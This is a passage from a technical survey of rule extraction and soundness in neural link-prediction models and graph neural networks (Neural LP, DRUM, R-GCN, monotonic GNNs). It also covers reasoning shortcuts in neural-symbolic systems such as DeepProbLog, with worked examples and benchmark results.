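Tena Cucala and colleagues repaired Neural LP by replacing its sums with maximums, and called the result max-Neural-LP. Ordinary matrix multiplication multiplies pairs of entries and adds the products, while their version keeps only the largest product. Ann's entry is then 1 whether she can reach Dan through Ben alone or through both Ben and Cat. Her score is 0.5 in both datasets, and the network never makes the suggestion.

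They also take the maximum over relations and over steps. Each score is then the highest confidence of any rule whose body matches the data, so it exceeds the classification threshold exactly when some matching rule's confidence does. If the extraction threshold is the same, the algorithm extracts exactly the rules with confidence above it, so the rules and the network agree on every dataset. The extraction algorithm is unchanged from Yang and colleagues' version.

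But the network can no longer combine weak evidence. Someone who was born in a country and lives there gets a score of 0.4 for citizenship, no more than someone who meets only one of those conditions.

Training might also make the sums harmless by pushing every weight towards 0 or 1. Johnson and colleagues point out that GLIDR's weights can settle close to a definite rule, and that extraction then loses little. In Neural LP, weights of exactly 0 and 1 would make the rules faithful for any threshold below 1, because one path would be enough to score 1. But each head could then have only one rule, and the first example, of an uncle, needed two.

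Tena Cucala and colleagues compared the accuracy of Neural LP and max-Neural-LP on tests with equal numbers of missing facts and false ones. Max-Neural-LP was more accurate on nine of the 12 datasets. On two of the WN18RR datasets, its accuracy was only 27% and 17%, compared with 48% and 46% for Neural LP. Answering "no" every time would have scored 50%, so Neural LP was not useful there either. On FB15K-237 and NELL-995, max-Neural-LP had a higher area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over many thresholds, on all eight datasets. In this experiment, requiring faithful rules reduced accuracy little, if at all, where Neural LP had learned something worth extracting.

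### Rules that count

DRUM adds up several products, or sub-models, each with its own weights. Wang and colleagues proved that it has the same problem as Neural LP. Its extracted rules are sound if the extraction threshold is high enough, but some DRUM models match no Datalog program. The chain rules they extracted recovered less than 7% of the network's predictions on the same 12 benchmarks, a smaller share than for Neural LP.

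Their first solution was to change the rule language and leave the network unchanged. Tena Cucala and colleagues had expected counting to require arithmetic or similar extensions, which make reasoning much harder for a computer. Wang and colleagues saw that inequalities are enough, because a rule only has to count until the score passes a fixed threshold.

In their example, a network suggests a diagnosis for people who have been in contact with patients. Each contact who has the disease adds 1 to the score, and the threshold is 1.5. The network therefore diagnoses Alice with flu if she has been in contact with at least two flu patients. One rule expresses this exactly:

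*contact*(x, z₁) ∧ *diagnose*(z₁, y) ∧ *contact*(x, z₂) ∧ *diagnose*(z₂, y) ∧ z₁ ≠ z₂ → *diagnose*(x, y)

In general, the rule repeats the chain until the copies together exceed the threshold, and adds inequalities so that no two copies match the same path. The social network's rule needs two copies, because 2 × 0.5 is more than 0.75. If its confidence were 0.01, the rule would need 76 copies, with 152 conditions plus 2,850 inequalities to keep the 76 people in the middle distinct.

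Different chains can also add up to a prediction, so the extraction algorithm has to try every combination of chains and every number of copies. The family dataset has 12 relations, and DRUM can use each in both directions. This gives 24 rule bodies with one condition and 576 with two. Even ignoring copies, these 600 bodies can be combined in 2⁶⁰⁰ ways for every head. Wang and colleagues proved that the algorithm always finishes with a faithful program, but considered it impractical to run on their trained networks.

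One version of the extraction method works on one dataset at a time. It writes one rule for each fact that the network predicts from that dataset, based on all the paths that contributed to the fact's score. These rules are sound for every dataset but guaranteed to be complete only for the one they were extracted from. The program took less than three minutes per benchmark, including one with about 1.5 million paths. The rules are enough for someone who has to account for a fixed set of decisions, but on new data the network can make predictions that none of them explains.

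The alternative was to simplify the network, as Tena Cucala and colleagues had done. Wang and colleagues tried two versions. SMDRUM stops counting paths but still adds up the results of its sub-models, while MMDRUM takes the maximum throughout. The table gives the accuracy of networks with three sub-models and rules of at most two conditions, averaged over the 12 benchmarks, where guessing would score 50%.

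| Network | What it adds up | Rules in a faithful program | Extracting that program | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRUM | Paths and sub-models | Repeated chains with inequalities | Impractical | 68.4% |
| SMDRUM | Sub-models only | Up to three chains joined by "and" | Unfinished after three hours on one dataset, with rules of up to three conditions | 63.9% |
| MMDRUM | Nothing | Single chains | Under 10 seconds per dataset | 59.0% |

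The averages don't show how much the gap between the networks varied across datasets. The networks were almost equally accurate on three of the four NELL-995 datasets, but on the other, DRUM found 76% of the missing facts and MMDRUM only 19%. On the family data, MMDRUM was the most accurate of the three, at 93.1% against 90.2% for DRUM. The ability to count and combine evidence therefore seems to matter for some relations and not others, and it is hard to know in advance which kind a dataset contains.

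### Programs too long to read

Wang and colleagues concede that their rules may be hard to interpret because they have so many conditions. This raises an objection to the whole approach. People wanted rules because they could not understand thousands of weights, but a faithful program with thousands of rules, or with 152 conditions in one rule, may be no easier to understand.

Max-Neural-LP's rules are short, but there could be a great many of them. The classification threshold that worked best for it was typically around 0.00001, and a faithful program must include every rule with a confidence above that. Since the confidences for one head add up to at most 1, the limit is just under 100,000 rules per head. The actual number may be far lower, but requiring the program to be faithful does not reduce it.

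Some of the length is unnecessary. One of the rules that Wang and colleagues extracted from SMDRUM was

*sister*(x, z₁) ∧ *sister*(z₁, y) ∧ *sister*(x, z₂) ∧ *brother*(y, z₂) → *sister*(x, y)

The same program also contained a rule with only the first two conditions. Whenever the longer rule applies, the shorter one does too, so deleting the longer one doesn't change the program's conclusions. Deleting rules because they look odd or have low confidence, however, may make the program less faithful to the network.

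How much the length of a rule set matters also depends on what the rules are for. In *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues imagine a lender that trains a network on past credit applications to support new decisions. They expect that extracting every rule could require a lot of computation, but that a representative subset can usually be extracted. If the rules in the subset are sound, the lender can promise that the network will recommend credit to anyone who meets the conditions of one of them. But suppose a regulator asks whether the network ever recommends credit on the basis of an applicant's nationality. Finding no such rule in the subset doesn't answer the question, because the rule could be among those left out. The regulator needs a complete set of rules, but a computer could search it for "nationality", so nobody would have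 to read the rest.

An applicant who asks about one decision needs much less. In *From monotonic graph neural networks to datalog and back* (2026), Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues give an algorithm for this case that works on a restricted class of graph neural networks. Given a fact the network has predicted, it finds one rule that derives the fact and is sound for the network on every dataset. In their experiments, it quickly produced short, simple rules, while they report extracting a full equivalent program for only some of their networks. The rule gives conditions that are enough for the prediction but not the other conditions that would also have been enough, so a rejected applicant could not use it to find out what to change.

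## Graph neural networks that learn no sound rule

Neural LP has no negative weights in its standard form, so extra facts can only add to a score. Most graph neural networks have both positive and negative weights, so an extra fact can lower a score and cancel a prediction. Morris and colleagues proved that the graph networks they trained in the usual way had no sound rules, even when they were more than 99% accurate.

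### From a graph to a prediction

In the simplest encoding, a graph neural network receives the dataset as a graph in which each node is an entity and each arrow's colour shows its relation. Each node has a list of zeros and ones that records the unary facts about its entity, and each position in the list is called a channel. In the small family graph, Victoria's node has a 1 in the *female* channel, and a *parent* arrow connects Christopher's node to hers.

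Each layer of the network then computes a new list for every node v:

new(v) = σ(b + A · old(v) + Σ_c B_c · Σ_u old(u))

The inner sum adds up the lists of every neighbour u that v reaches by an arrow of colour c. Training sets the constants b, the table of weights A for the node's own list, and one table B_c for each relation. The function σ is usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. After the last layer, each channel again stands for a predicate, and the network predicts a fact if the channel's value reaches a threshold.

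This encoding only produces new unary facts. To predict relations, Morris and colleagues used a version with extra nodes for pairs of entities, where the channels stand for binary predicates. It can predict a relation between two entities only if some input fact contains both. No fact in the small family graph contains both Christopher and Colin, so such a network could not predict that Christopher is Colin's grandparent, whatever its weights.

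### How an added fact cancels a prediction

Suppose a one-layer network predicts *has_daughter*. It adds 1 to a person's score for each child listed as female and, because of a chance pattern in the training data, subtracts 0.1 for each woman the person knows. The threshold is 0.75. Christopher scores 1 because of Victoria, so the network predicts *has_daughter*(Christopher). If we add the facts that he knows three other women, his score drops to 0.7 and the network no longer makes the prediction, although Victoria is still his daughter.

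Compare the rule

*parent*(x, y) ∧ *female*(y) → *has_daughter*(x)

Substituting Christopher for x and Victoria for y turns both conditions into facts, and adding facts cannot change that. The same is true of every rule without negation. A model is monotonic if adding facts to its input never removes a prediction. Datalog programs are monotonic and this network is not, so no Datalog program can match its predictions on every input.

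Negative weights are useful when a relation has real exceptions. For example, an only child stops being one when they get a sibling, and a monotonic model could not learn this.

### Safe and unbounded channels

A network can be monotonic for some predicates but not for others. Morris and colleagues therefore classify each output channel by tracing its weights back to the input. All input channels count as safe. In later layers, a channel is safe if it has no negative incoming weights and receives nothing from an unsafe channel. Adding facts can never lower the value of a safe channel. Suppose a layer has four channels and only the third is unsafe. A channel in the next layer with the weights 1, 0, 0 and 2 is safe. One with the weights 1, 0, 1 and 4 is unsafe because it uses the third channel, and one with the weights −8, −1, 0 and −2 is unsafe because it has negative weights.

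Some unsafe channels are monotonic too, because two negative weights in a row can cancel out. If new facts can only lower one channel, a negative weight on that channel means they can only raise the next. Morris and colleagues call a channel increasing if their analysis of the weights shows that its value can never fall as facts are added, and stable if it shows that the value can never change. The cancelling works only within a node's own list, because with a negative weight on the neighbours' lists, a new neighbour can always bring the total down.

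A channel is unbounded if added facts can lower the sum behind it without limit. *Has_daughter* is unbounded in the example, since every additional female acquaintance subtracts another 0.1. For deeper networks, the proof connects many new entities to the entity in question through a chain of arrows. With enough of them, their negative effect outweighs everything else, and the score drops below the threshold. The original facts remain, so any rule that applied before still gives its conclusion, but the network no longer does. Therefore, no rule with an unbounded channel as its head can be sound.

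A computer can look for such a crowd by trying different chains of relations and different properties for the new entities. Finding one proves that a channel is unbounded, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is bounded. Morris and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations for each network and showed that nearly every channel that was neither increasing nor stable was unbounded.

### Checking a rule on its smallest dataset

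*On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for checking candidate rules in fully monotonic networks. The same method can check any candidate rule for the increasing and stable channels. It builds the smallest dataset that satisfies the rule's body, runs the network on it, and checks whether the network predicts the head. It repeats this for every way two variables could stand for the same entity.

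Checking the *has_daughter* rule requires two datasets, one with the facts *parent*(a, b) and *female*(b), and the other with *parent*(a, a) and *female*(a). The second is needed because soundness covers every dataset, even impossible ones where someone is their own parent. If the network predicts *has_daughter*(a) from both, and the channel is monotonic, the rule is sound. This is because any dataset to which the rule applies contains a copy of one of these two, and the remaining facts cannot lower the score.

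The network with the weight of −0.1 also passes this check, since it gives a score of 1 on both datasets, but the rule is unsound for it, as in the example with three acquaintances. Passing the check proves soundness only if the channel is monotonic. If a network fails the check, the rule is unsound for that network whether or not the channel is monotonic, because the small dataset is a counterexample.

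### What R-GCN learned

Morris and colleagues applied these methods to R-GCN (relational graph convolutional network), a common baseline for knowledge graph completion. They trained a two-layer version ten times on each dataset. Three datasets were standard benchmarks based on Freebase, NELL and WordNet. For the others, they applied a known set of rules to a graph from WordNet or Freebase and added the conclusions to the data, so that they could check whether each planted rule was sound for the trained network. To make the task as easy as possible, they also built versions in which most of the positive examples followed from rules of the simplest kind, R(x, y) → S(x, y).

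In the standard R-GCN, every output channel was unbounded on every dataset. The network therefore had no sound rules, even on the easy version of WordNet, where its accuracy was 99.66%.

They then trained a monotonic version by setting every negative weight to zero after each training step. On the easy WordNet data, its accuracy was 99.67% and 98% of the planted rules were sound. On the easy Freebase data, which has many more relations, its accuracy was the same, but only 51.9% of the planted rules were sound. The rest failed the check on their smallest datasets.

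The monotonic network for the easy WordNet data had 24 sound rules with one condition and 2,348 with two. The second number is inflated because adding any condition to a sound rule produces another sound rule.

Two further datasets mixed ordinary rules with rules that have exceptions, such as

R(x, y) ∧ ¬S(y, z) → T(x, y)

where ¬ means "not". A rule of this form could express that a patient takes a prescribed drug unless some agency has recalled it. For the dataset in the table below, Morris and colleagues deliberately included false examples in which the exception applied, so a network that ignored exceptions would do badly. They also trained intermediate versions of R-GCN, in which they set the smallest weights to zero until more than a chosen share of the output channels was increasing or stable.

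| Training | Unbounded output channels | Planted rules without exceptions that were sound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard R-GCN | 100% | 0% | 89.0% |
| More than 0% of channels increasing or stable | 90.9% | 0% | 79.5% |
| More than 25% | 72.7% | 8% | 71.1% |
| More than 50% | 45.5% | 30% | 69.6% |
| No negative weights | 0% | 52% | 66.9% |

The first step, making about one channel in eleven monotonic, reduced accuracy the most, by almost ten percentage points, and made none of the planted rules sound. On the other mixed dataset, the network without negative weights found 85% of the true facts, but about 41% of its predictions were false. Morris and colleagues think it had learned the rules without their exceptions.

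On the three standard benchmarks, removing negative weights increased accuracy from 60.4% to 91.9% on NELL, from 68.4% to 75.0% on Freebase, and from 94.0% to 95.2% on WordNet. The NELL result may be due more to the threshold than to what the networks learned. Morris and colleagues chose each threshold on a validation set, and point out that few of its facts were usable because most of the pairs never occurred together in the input. The area under the precision-recall curve on that set, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, was slightly higher for the standard network.

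In theory, the restriction should do no harm when the pattern to be learned is monotonic. *Preservation Theorems for Unravelling-Invariant Classes* (Wałęga and Cuenca Grau, 2026) proves that monotonic graph networks can express exactly the conditions that can be built from "and", "or" and "at least k neighbours such that", without "not". *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (2026), by the same authors, adds that every monotonic network has an equivalent without negative weights. These results concern networks that classify nodes, and they guarantee only that suitable weights exist, so training might not find them.

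### Predicting links with a scoring function

Most graph networks for this task compute a list of numbers for each entity instead of using pair nodes. A scoring function then takes a relation and the lists for two entities and returns a score, so these networks can predict a relation between any two entities. Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025) asked which scoring functions can be made monotonic in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*.

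RESCAL, for example, scores a relation R between entities with lists of numbers h and t as hᵀM_R t. It multiplies every number in h by every number in t, weights the products using a table M_R, and adds them up. If the table and the lists contain no negative numbers, raising any number in the lists can't lower the score. TransE uses −‖h + r − t‖, the negative distance between h + r and t, where r is a list for the relation. With single numbers, h = 2, r = 1 and t = 3 give a distance of 0, the best possible score. If a new fact raises h to 4, the score falls to −2. No choice of r can prevent such drops, so TransE cannot be monotonic.

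Morris and colleagues proved that every monotonic network that takes the maximum over neighbours and uses a monotonic scoring function has an exactly equivalent finite Datalog program. They proved the same for networks that sum over neighbours, with a narrower class of scoring functions that includes the non-negative version of RESCAL. In the rules of these programs, the conditions on x share no variables with the conditions on y, because the scoring function receives only two lists, each describing the surroundings of one entity. Its score therefore cannot depend on whether x's child and y's parent are the same person.

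This has an awkward consequence for the grandparent rule. If it is sound for a network of this kind that takes maximums, some broader rule with separate conditions on x and y must be sound as well, such as

*parent*(x, z₁) ∧ *parent*(z₂, y) → *grandparent*(x, y)

This rule makes everyone with a child a grandparent of everyone with a parent. In the small family graph, Victoria would be a grandparent of her own children. The network cannot be guaranteed to find every grandparent unless it also predicts false ones.

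The choice of scoring function can add rules. DistMult, a simpler relative of RESCAL, gives a relation between two entities the same score in both directions. If a network with DistMult has a sound rule for *parent*(x, y), the rule with the same body and the head *parent*(y, x) must also be sound.

In experiments with RESCAL and maximums, removing negative weights reduced accuracy from 92.7% to 88.6% on WordNet data with planted rules of the form R(x, y) → S(x, y). Of these planted rules, 60% were sound. With planted symmetric rules, R(x, y) → R(y, x), accuracy fell from 96.1% to 94.3%, and 92% of the rules were sound. Training was also harder, because the weights drifted towards zero until Morris and colleagues made the true examples count 50 times as much.

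On the Freebase benchmark, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 91.0%. The standard network accepted 96.5% of the true facts but also almost 80% of the false ones, so its threshold was much too low for the test graph. On the validation data, however, the restriction cut the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.96 to 0.61. Morris and colleagues suspect that the standard networks overfit. But a threshold that suits one graph and not another would produce the same pattern, and the standard network would then be better at ranking facts than its accuracy suggests.

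A large number of sound rules can mean little, because a network that predicted every possible fact would make every rule sound. With a scoring function called NAM, itself a small neural network, 970 of the 980 possible one-condition rules on NELL were sound because the network predicted nearly everything. It accepted all the true facts, but almost half of its predictions were false.

### Averaging over neighbours

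The original R-GCN divides each sum by the number of neighbours, which gives an average, whereas Morris and colleagues had set the divisor to 1. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) studies networks that take averages and have no negative weights. These networks are still not monotonic, because a new neighbour can lower an average.

Suppose a network scores *has_daughter* as the share of a person's children who are listed as female, plus a constant b, and predicts it when the score is at least t. A parent with one daughter among n children scores 1/n + b. For the *has_daughter* rule to be sound, this score must be at least t for every n. Since 1/n approaches zero as n grows, b must be at least t. The network then predicts *has_daughter* for every parent, including those with only sons.

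Morris and Horrocks proved more generally that whenever a rule from a broad monotonic class is sound for such a network, simpler sound rules already cover it. These simpler rules can only check an entity's own properties and whether it has any neighbour through a given relation. With pair nodes, they all have the form R₁(x, y) ∧ R₂(x, y) → R₃(x, y), with any number of conditions on the same pair in the same order.

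A symmetric rule such as *married*(x, y) → *married*(y, x) doesn't fit this form. On the WordNet data with planted symmetric rules, the averaging networks without negative weights were 100% accurate but had only 0.4 sound rules on average over five runs. Networks that used sums were also 100% accurate, and all the planted rules were sound for them.

Removing negative weights otherwise affected accuracy much as it did for sums. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.4% on NELL, but fell from 86.2% to 71.6% on the WordNet data with exceptions and from 97.1% to 91.5% on a university dataset, where the task is to classify entities as students, professors, courses and so on.

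Some averaging networks match no program in first-order logic, a language much richer than Datalog. One example predicts a property when at least half of an entity's neighbours have it. Morris and Horrocks therefore also construct a rule for each prediction. The rule describes the entity's surroundings and limits how many neighbours the entity can have, so that extra ones cannot dilute the average. These rules are sound but long, averaging 25 conditions on the university data. However, one of the simpler rules was enough for all but 22 of about 1,990 correct predictions.

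Some of the simpler rules made sense, such as one that classified research assistants as graduate students. Another had no conditions and classified everything as a publication. Publications in this dataset have no incoming arrows, so the network could not recognise them from their neighbours and predicted the class by default. The extracted rule exposed this mistake even though the network was over 90% accurate.

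### Does "no sound rule" mean that the relation is unlearned?

Morris and colleagues argue that their R-GCN results cast doubt on accuracy as a measure for knowledge graph completion. The results do not show that R-GCN failed to learn the planted relations, because a single counterexample makes a rule unsound, however strange that counterexample is. If the weight on female acquaintances were −0.00001 instead of −0.1, Christopher would have to know more than 25,000 women before the network stopped predicting that he has a daughter, yet the rule would be just as unsound. The proof guarantees that adding enough entities will produce a counterexample, but it sets no limit on how many are needed.

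About half of the planted Freebase rules failed on a dataset containing only the rule's own conditions. Such small datasets are also unusual, because real entities usually come with other facts, which the network may rely on to reach the right answer. The symmetric WordNet rules are the clearest case. Summing and averaging networks both predicted these rules' consequences perfectly on the test data, although the rules were sound only for the summing networks.

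The false test facts used random relations between entities, so the network had to identify the right relation, not just detect that two entities were connected. High accuracy on the planted data is therefore good evidence that R-GCN learned something close to the relations, at least for graphs like those it was trained on.

Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) avoid unnatural datasets by seeking a weaker guarantee. In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, they study a linear graph network that classifies documents, for example by topic. For each document, they find a minimal set of words, in it and in nearby documents, that keeps the predicted class the same no matter which other words are deleted. This guarantee covers changes to the words but not to the graph, so adding many new nodes cannot refute it. They build general rules from these sets and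 evaluate them only by how often the rules agree with the network on benchmark data.

Sarkar and Paul (2026), in *Pricing Symbolic Rules by What GNNs Leave Unlearned*, instead measure how much a trained network's predictions would improve if it were also given a rule's value. If they would not improve, the network has already learned everything the rule could contribute on that kind of data, whether or not the rule is sound. On a set of molecules, their method found that the networks had not fully learned a penalty for rings of more than six atoms.

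Unsoundness matters more if the graph can change. Nobody in a family graph has 25,000 neighbours, but a country in a large knowledge graph might, and a tiny negative weight could then cancel a correct prediction. Unsoundness also matters to a lender who wants to promise credit on stated conditions, because further facts in an applicant's file could reverse the decision. Morris and colleagues leave relaxed definitions of soundness to future work. One option is to limit how many facts or neighbours a counterexample may add, which would distinguish a rule that fails after three added neighbours from one that fails after 25,000.

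## Whether a predicate means what its name says

The digit program and the self-driving car need no rule extraction, because programmers wrote their rules. But a network learns the predicates in those rules from the final labels alone, so the predicates may not have their intended meaning.

A symbol's grounding is its link to the things that activate it. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a formal system can mean anything if the system only relates them to other symbols. He called this the symbol grounding problem and compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. A neural-symbolic system also connects its symbols to images through a neural network, but the network can learn the wrong connections. Marconato and colleagues treat reasoning shortcuts as failures of grounding in this sense.

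### Counting the shortcuts

An image has true concepts g, and the network reports concepts c. In the driving example, both are pairs of the form (pedestrian, red light), so g = (1, 0) means that there is a pedestrian and no red light. The inference layer β maps (0, 0) to "go" and the other three pairs to "stop". A map α summarises what the network has learned, where α(g) is the pair the network reports when the true pair is g. If every concept has its intended meaning, α is the identity, so α(g) = g for every pair.

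Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, defined a reasoning shortcut as a solution that fits the training labels as well as possible without recovering the true concepts. In terms of maps, α is a shortcut if it meets three conditions:

- α differs from the identity for at least one g.
- The network is able to learn α.
- β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

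They also gave a formula for the number of shortcuts:

Σ_{α ∈ A} 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in S] − 1

A is the set of maps that the network can learn, and S is the set of concept combinations in the training data. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the maps that fit all the labels. Subtracting 1 excludes the identity map from the count. The formula assumes that an image determines its true concepts and that the concepts determine the label.

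Suppose the training images cover all four combinations and the network can learn any map. It could map each of the four true pairs to any of four reported pairs, which gives 4⁴ = 256 maps. An image with neither a pedestrian nor a red light is labelled "go", so the network must report (0, 0). For each of the other three kinds of image, it can report (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), since all three lead to "stop". That leaves 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps that fit every label, and 26 of them are shortcuts. In general, a label shared by M combinations multiplies the count by M^M.

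One of the 26 other maps swaps pedestrians and red lights. Another reports both whenever either is present, and a third reports only a red light in those same cases. Collecting more images of the same four kinds would not help rule these maps out, because all 27 already give the right action for each kind.

Training does not favor the identity. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) points out that the probability of a label is a sum over all the concept combinations that produce it, so how the network divides the probability among them does not affect the total. In the earlier digit example, the probability of the sum 8 would rise from 0.74 to 1 whether the network became certain of 3 and 5 or of 5 and 3.

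The formula counts only deterministic shortcuts, where the same true pair always leads to the same reported pair. A network can also give (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of 0.5 each. For systems based on probabilistic logic, such as DeepProbLog, Marconato and colleagues proved that all such cases are mixtures of deterministic solutions. Therefore, if the count is zero, a network that fits the labels perfectly must have learned the right concepts.

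### When the rule changes

A shortcut does no harm if the rule stays the same and only the action matters, but it becomes a problem when someone reuses the predicates under a rule that treats them differently. Marconato and colleagues imagine installing the car's concept extractor in an ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency as long as nobody is in the road. The table shows this example for the shortcut that reports a red light in all three cases.

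| In view | Network reports | Ordinary rule | Emergency: correct action | Emergency: action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light | Red light | Stop | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Both | Red light | Stop | Stop | Go |

The ambulance drives at the pedestrian even though its new rule is correct and the car had stopped every time. A formal proof that the ambulance always stops when *pedestrian* is true would not protect people when the predicate is false for them.

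Some shortcuts are less dangerous. To act correctly under both rules, the network must output (0, 1) for a red light with no pedestrian, but it may output either (1, 0) or (1, 1) for any image with a pedestrian. Four of the 27 maps, including the identity, meet these conditions. The other 23 would lead to a wrong action in at least one kind of emergency.

In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) ran a version of this test on computer-generated traffic scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. They scored the actions by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is given here from 0 to 100. When they switched to the emergency rules, DeepProbLog's score fell from 80 to 62. The score for Logic Tensor Networks, a design in which statements can be partly true, fell from 82 to 72.

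### Four causes

Each part of the counting formula corresponds to something a designer might change.

The knowledge enters through β. The rule "Stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" is ambiguous because three combinations of pedestrian and red light share the label "stop". If the label were instead 2 × pedestrian + red light, each combination would have its own number from 0 to 3, and the only map that fits would be the identity. Designers can't always make such a change. Changing the rule of addition, for example, would give the wrong sums.

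If rules only describe what should follow from a concept, a network can also satisfy them by never using the concept. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) describes a digit classifier that receives no labelled 6s, only the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The classifier can satisfy this rule by never recognising a 9 in a rotated image, and it then learns nothing about 6s.

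The coverage of the data determines S. If pedestrians appear in the training images only at red lights, no label limits what the network may report for a pedestrian at a green light. The number of maps that fit then rises from 27 to 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36.

The loss, the quantity that training minimises, determines the condition inside the bracket. In ordinary training, the loss penalises only wrong labels. Adding other terms, such as a penalty for failing to reconstruct the image from the concepts, can exclude some of the maps.

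Restricting A, the family of learnable maps, can eliminate all shortcuts. Suppose each learned concept may depend only on its own true concept, so that *pedestrian* depends only on whether there is a pedestrian. An image with neither a pedestrian nor a red light has to lead to "go", so each predicate must be false when its own object is absent. When a pedestrian appears alone, *red_light* is therefore false, and *pedestrian* has to be true for the car to stop. The same argument applies to a lone red light, so the identity is the only map left.

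A network that takes one whole image as input does not meet this condition. It computes both outputs from the same pixels, usually through the same hidden layers, so the pixels that show a pedestrian can also influence *red_light*, even if each predicate has its own output unit. Preventing this would require passing each predicate only the relevant part of the image, but finding the part with the pedestrian already requires a way of recognising pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues note that hand-drawn boxes around the objects are rarely available, and that automatic object detectors introduce errors. The digit program avoids the problem because each digit arrives as a separate image.

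Separate processing also doesn't guarantee that a predicate's meaning matches its name. If the training images show pedestrians only at red lights, a network can still learn never to report a pedestrian, because the light alone explains every stop. If the label is whether two bits differ, a network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still predicts every label correctly.

### How often trained systems take shortcuts

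The formula shows which shortcuts are possible, but a network could still learn the intended concepts by luck. Marconato and colleagues tested whether this happens when networks learn to add two digits or to compute parity, where the label indicates whether three bits contain an odd number of 1s. The training data for both tasks covered every combination of concepts. For each design, they trained models until 30 fitted the labels almost perfectly.

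On the parity task, all of these models had learned shortcuts, although the network received the true bits as input and only had to copy them. On addition, the share of models that had learned shortcuts was 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 100% for Logic Tensor Networks and 82.9% for the semantic loss, which uses the rules only as a penalty during training. Processing each bit or digit separately reduced the share to 0% in every case. A network that processes both digits together can output them in the wrong order without changing the sum, and separate processing prevents this.

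Bortolotti and colleagues built their benchmark suite, rsbench, from tasks that allow shortcuts. The table gives F1 scores for three of these tasks, first for the labels and then for the concepts. The digit task is addition, with training pairs of digits that are either both even or both odd. In the shapes task, the system has to decide whether images of coloured shapes follow the same pattern.

| System | Digits | Shapes | Driving |
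|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 94 / 6 | 87 / 25 | 80 / 49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 66 / 5 | 77 / 35 | 82 / 46 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 89 / 44 | 36 / 59 | 60 / 61 |
| Plain neural network | 57 / 7 | 72 / 33 | 93 / 44 |
| Network built on CLIP | 62 / 4 | 99 / 32 | 90 / 43 |

DeepProbLog scored 6 on digits, while guessing each digit at random would score about 10. Its sums were still nearly perfect, so the network had learned a consistent but wrong reading of the digits. It used only about half of the available digits.

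The concept bottleneck models are not directly comparable, because Bortolotti and colleagues gave them some concept labels, such as 100 labelled examples of the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9. The last two systems have no predicates, so the researchers had to estimate their concepts from the networks' internal activity. (CLIP is a model trained on images and their captions.) The researchers warn that this method can miss concepts a network has learned, which may partly explain the low scores in those two rows.

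### What the remedies achieve

The counts in the driving example show how much ambiguity different remedies remove, assuming that the training images cover all four combinations and that each remedy works perfectly.

| Change to the training | Shortcuts left |
|---|---|
| None | 26 |
| The concepts must keep all four combinations distinct | 5 |
| Labels for *red_light* on every image | 3 |
| The emergency rule as a second task | 3 |
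| Labels for both concepts on every image | 0 |

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, and labelling every combination of concepts rules out every mapping except the identity. But this is expensive, because the 21 yes-or-no concepts in the driving benchmarks have more than two million combinations. If only some are labelled, a flexible network may learn those correctly and still get others wrong.

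On real dashcam images, Marconato and colleagues found that concept labels raised DeepProbLog's F1 score for concepts from 39 to 61 but lowered its score for actions from 71 to 68. The concepts for turning left stayed poor because many of their labels were wrong. If the system had been reaching some correct actions through wrong concepts, correcting those concepts would probably lower its accuracy on actions.

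Training on several tasks at once works because a map has to fit the labels of all of them, but the second task has to separate the right concepts. A toy case from Marconato and colleagues has two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. If the labels also include whether the first digit is larger, a network can still read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. If the labels include the products, 20 and 6, instead of the comparison, they determine which two digits are in each pair but not their order. Only the intended reading fits the sum, the product and the comparison together.

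In an experiment with three pairs of digits, DeepProbLog's F1 score for digits was 0 when it learned only sums, 38 when it learned only products, and 99.8 when it learned both. Learning both requires a second set of labels, and in a real application it may not be obvious which second task would help.

Reconstruction, which needs no extra labels, trains a second network to redraw the image from the concepts and some information about style, such as the handwriting. If the first network mapped 3s and 5s to the same digit, the second could not reliably draw the right one. In theory, this excludes every map that merges two combinations of concepts. It would solve one of the tasks that Takemura and Inoue used, in which the only training examples are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. With the digits 0 to 4, only two wrong maps fit these examples, and both merge digits. One maps 2 and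 4 to 3, and the other maps 1 and 3 to 1.

Reconstruction cannot prevent predicates from swapping meanings, though, because an image is just as easy to redraw after the swap. A whole traffic scene is also hard to redraw from a list of concepts.

Some remedies work only in combination. On a task with even and odd pairs of digits, Marconato and colleagues found that DeepProbLog's F1 score for digits stayed at 0.1 with reconstruction alone, with labels for some of the concepts alone, and with only a loss term that encourages the network to use all the digits equally often. With all three, the score rose to 96. A network trained with the semantic loss instead of DeepProbLog reached only 47 with the same combination.

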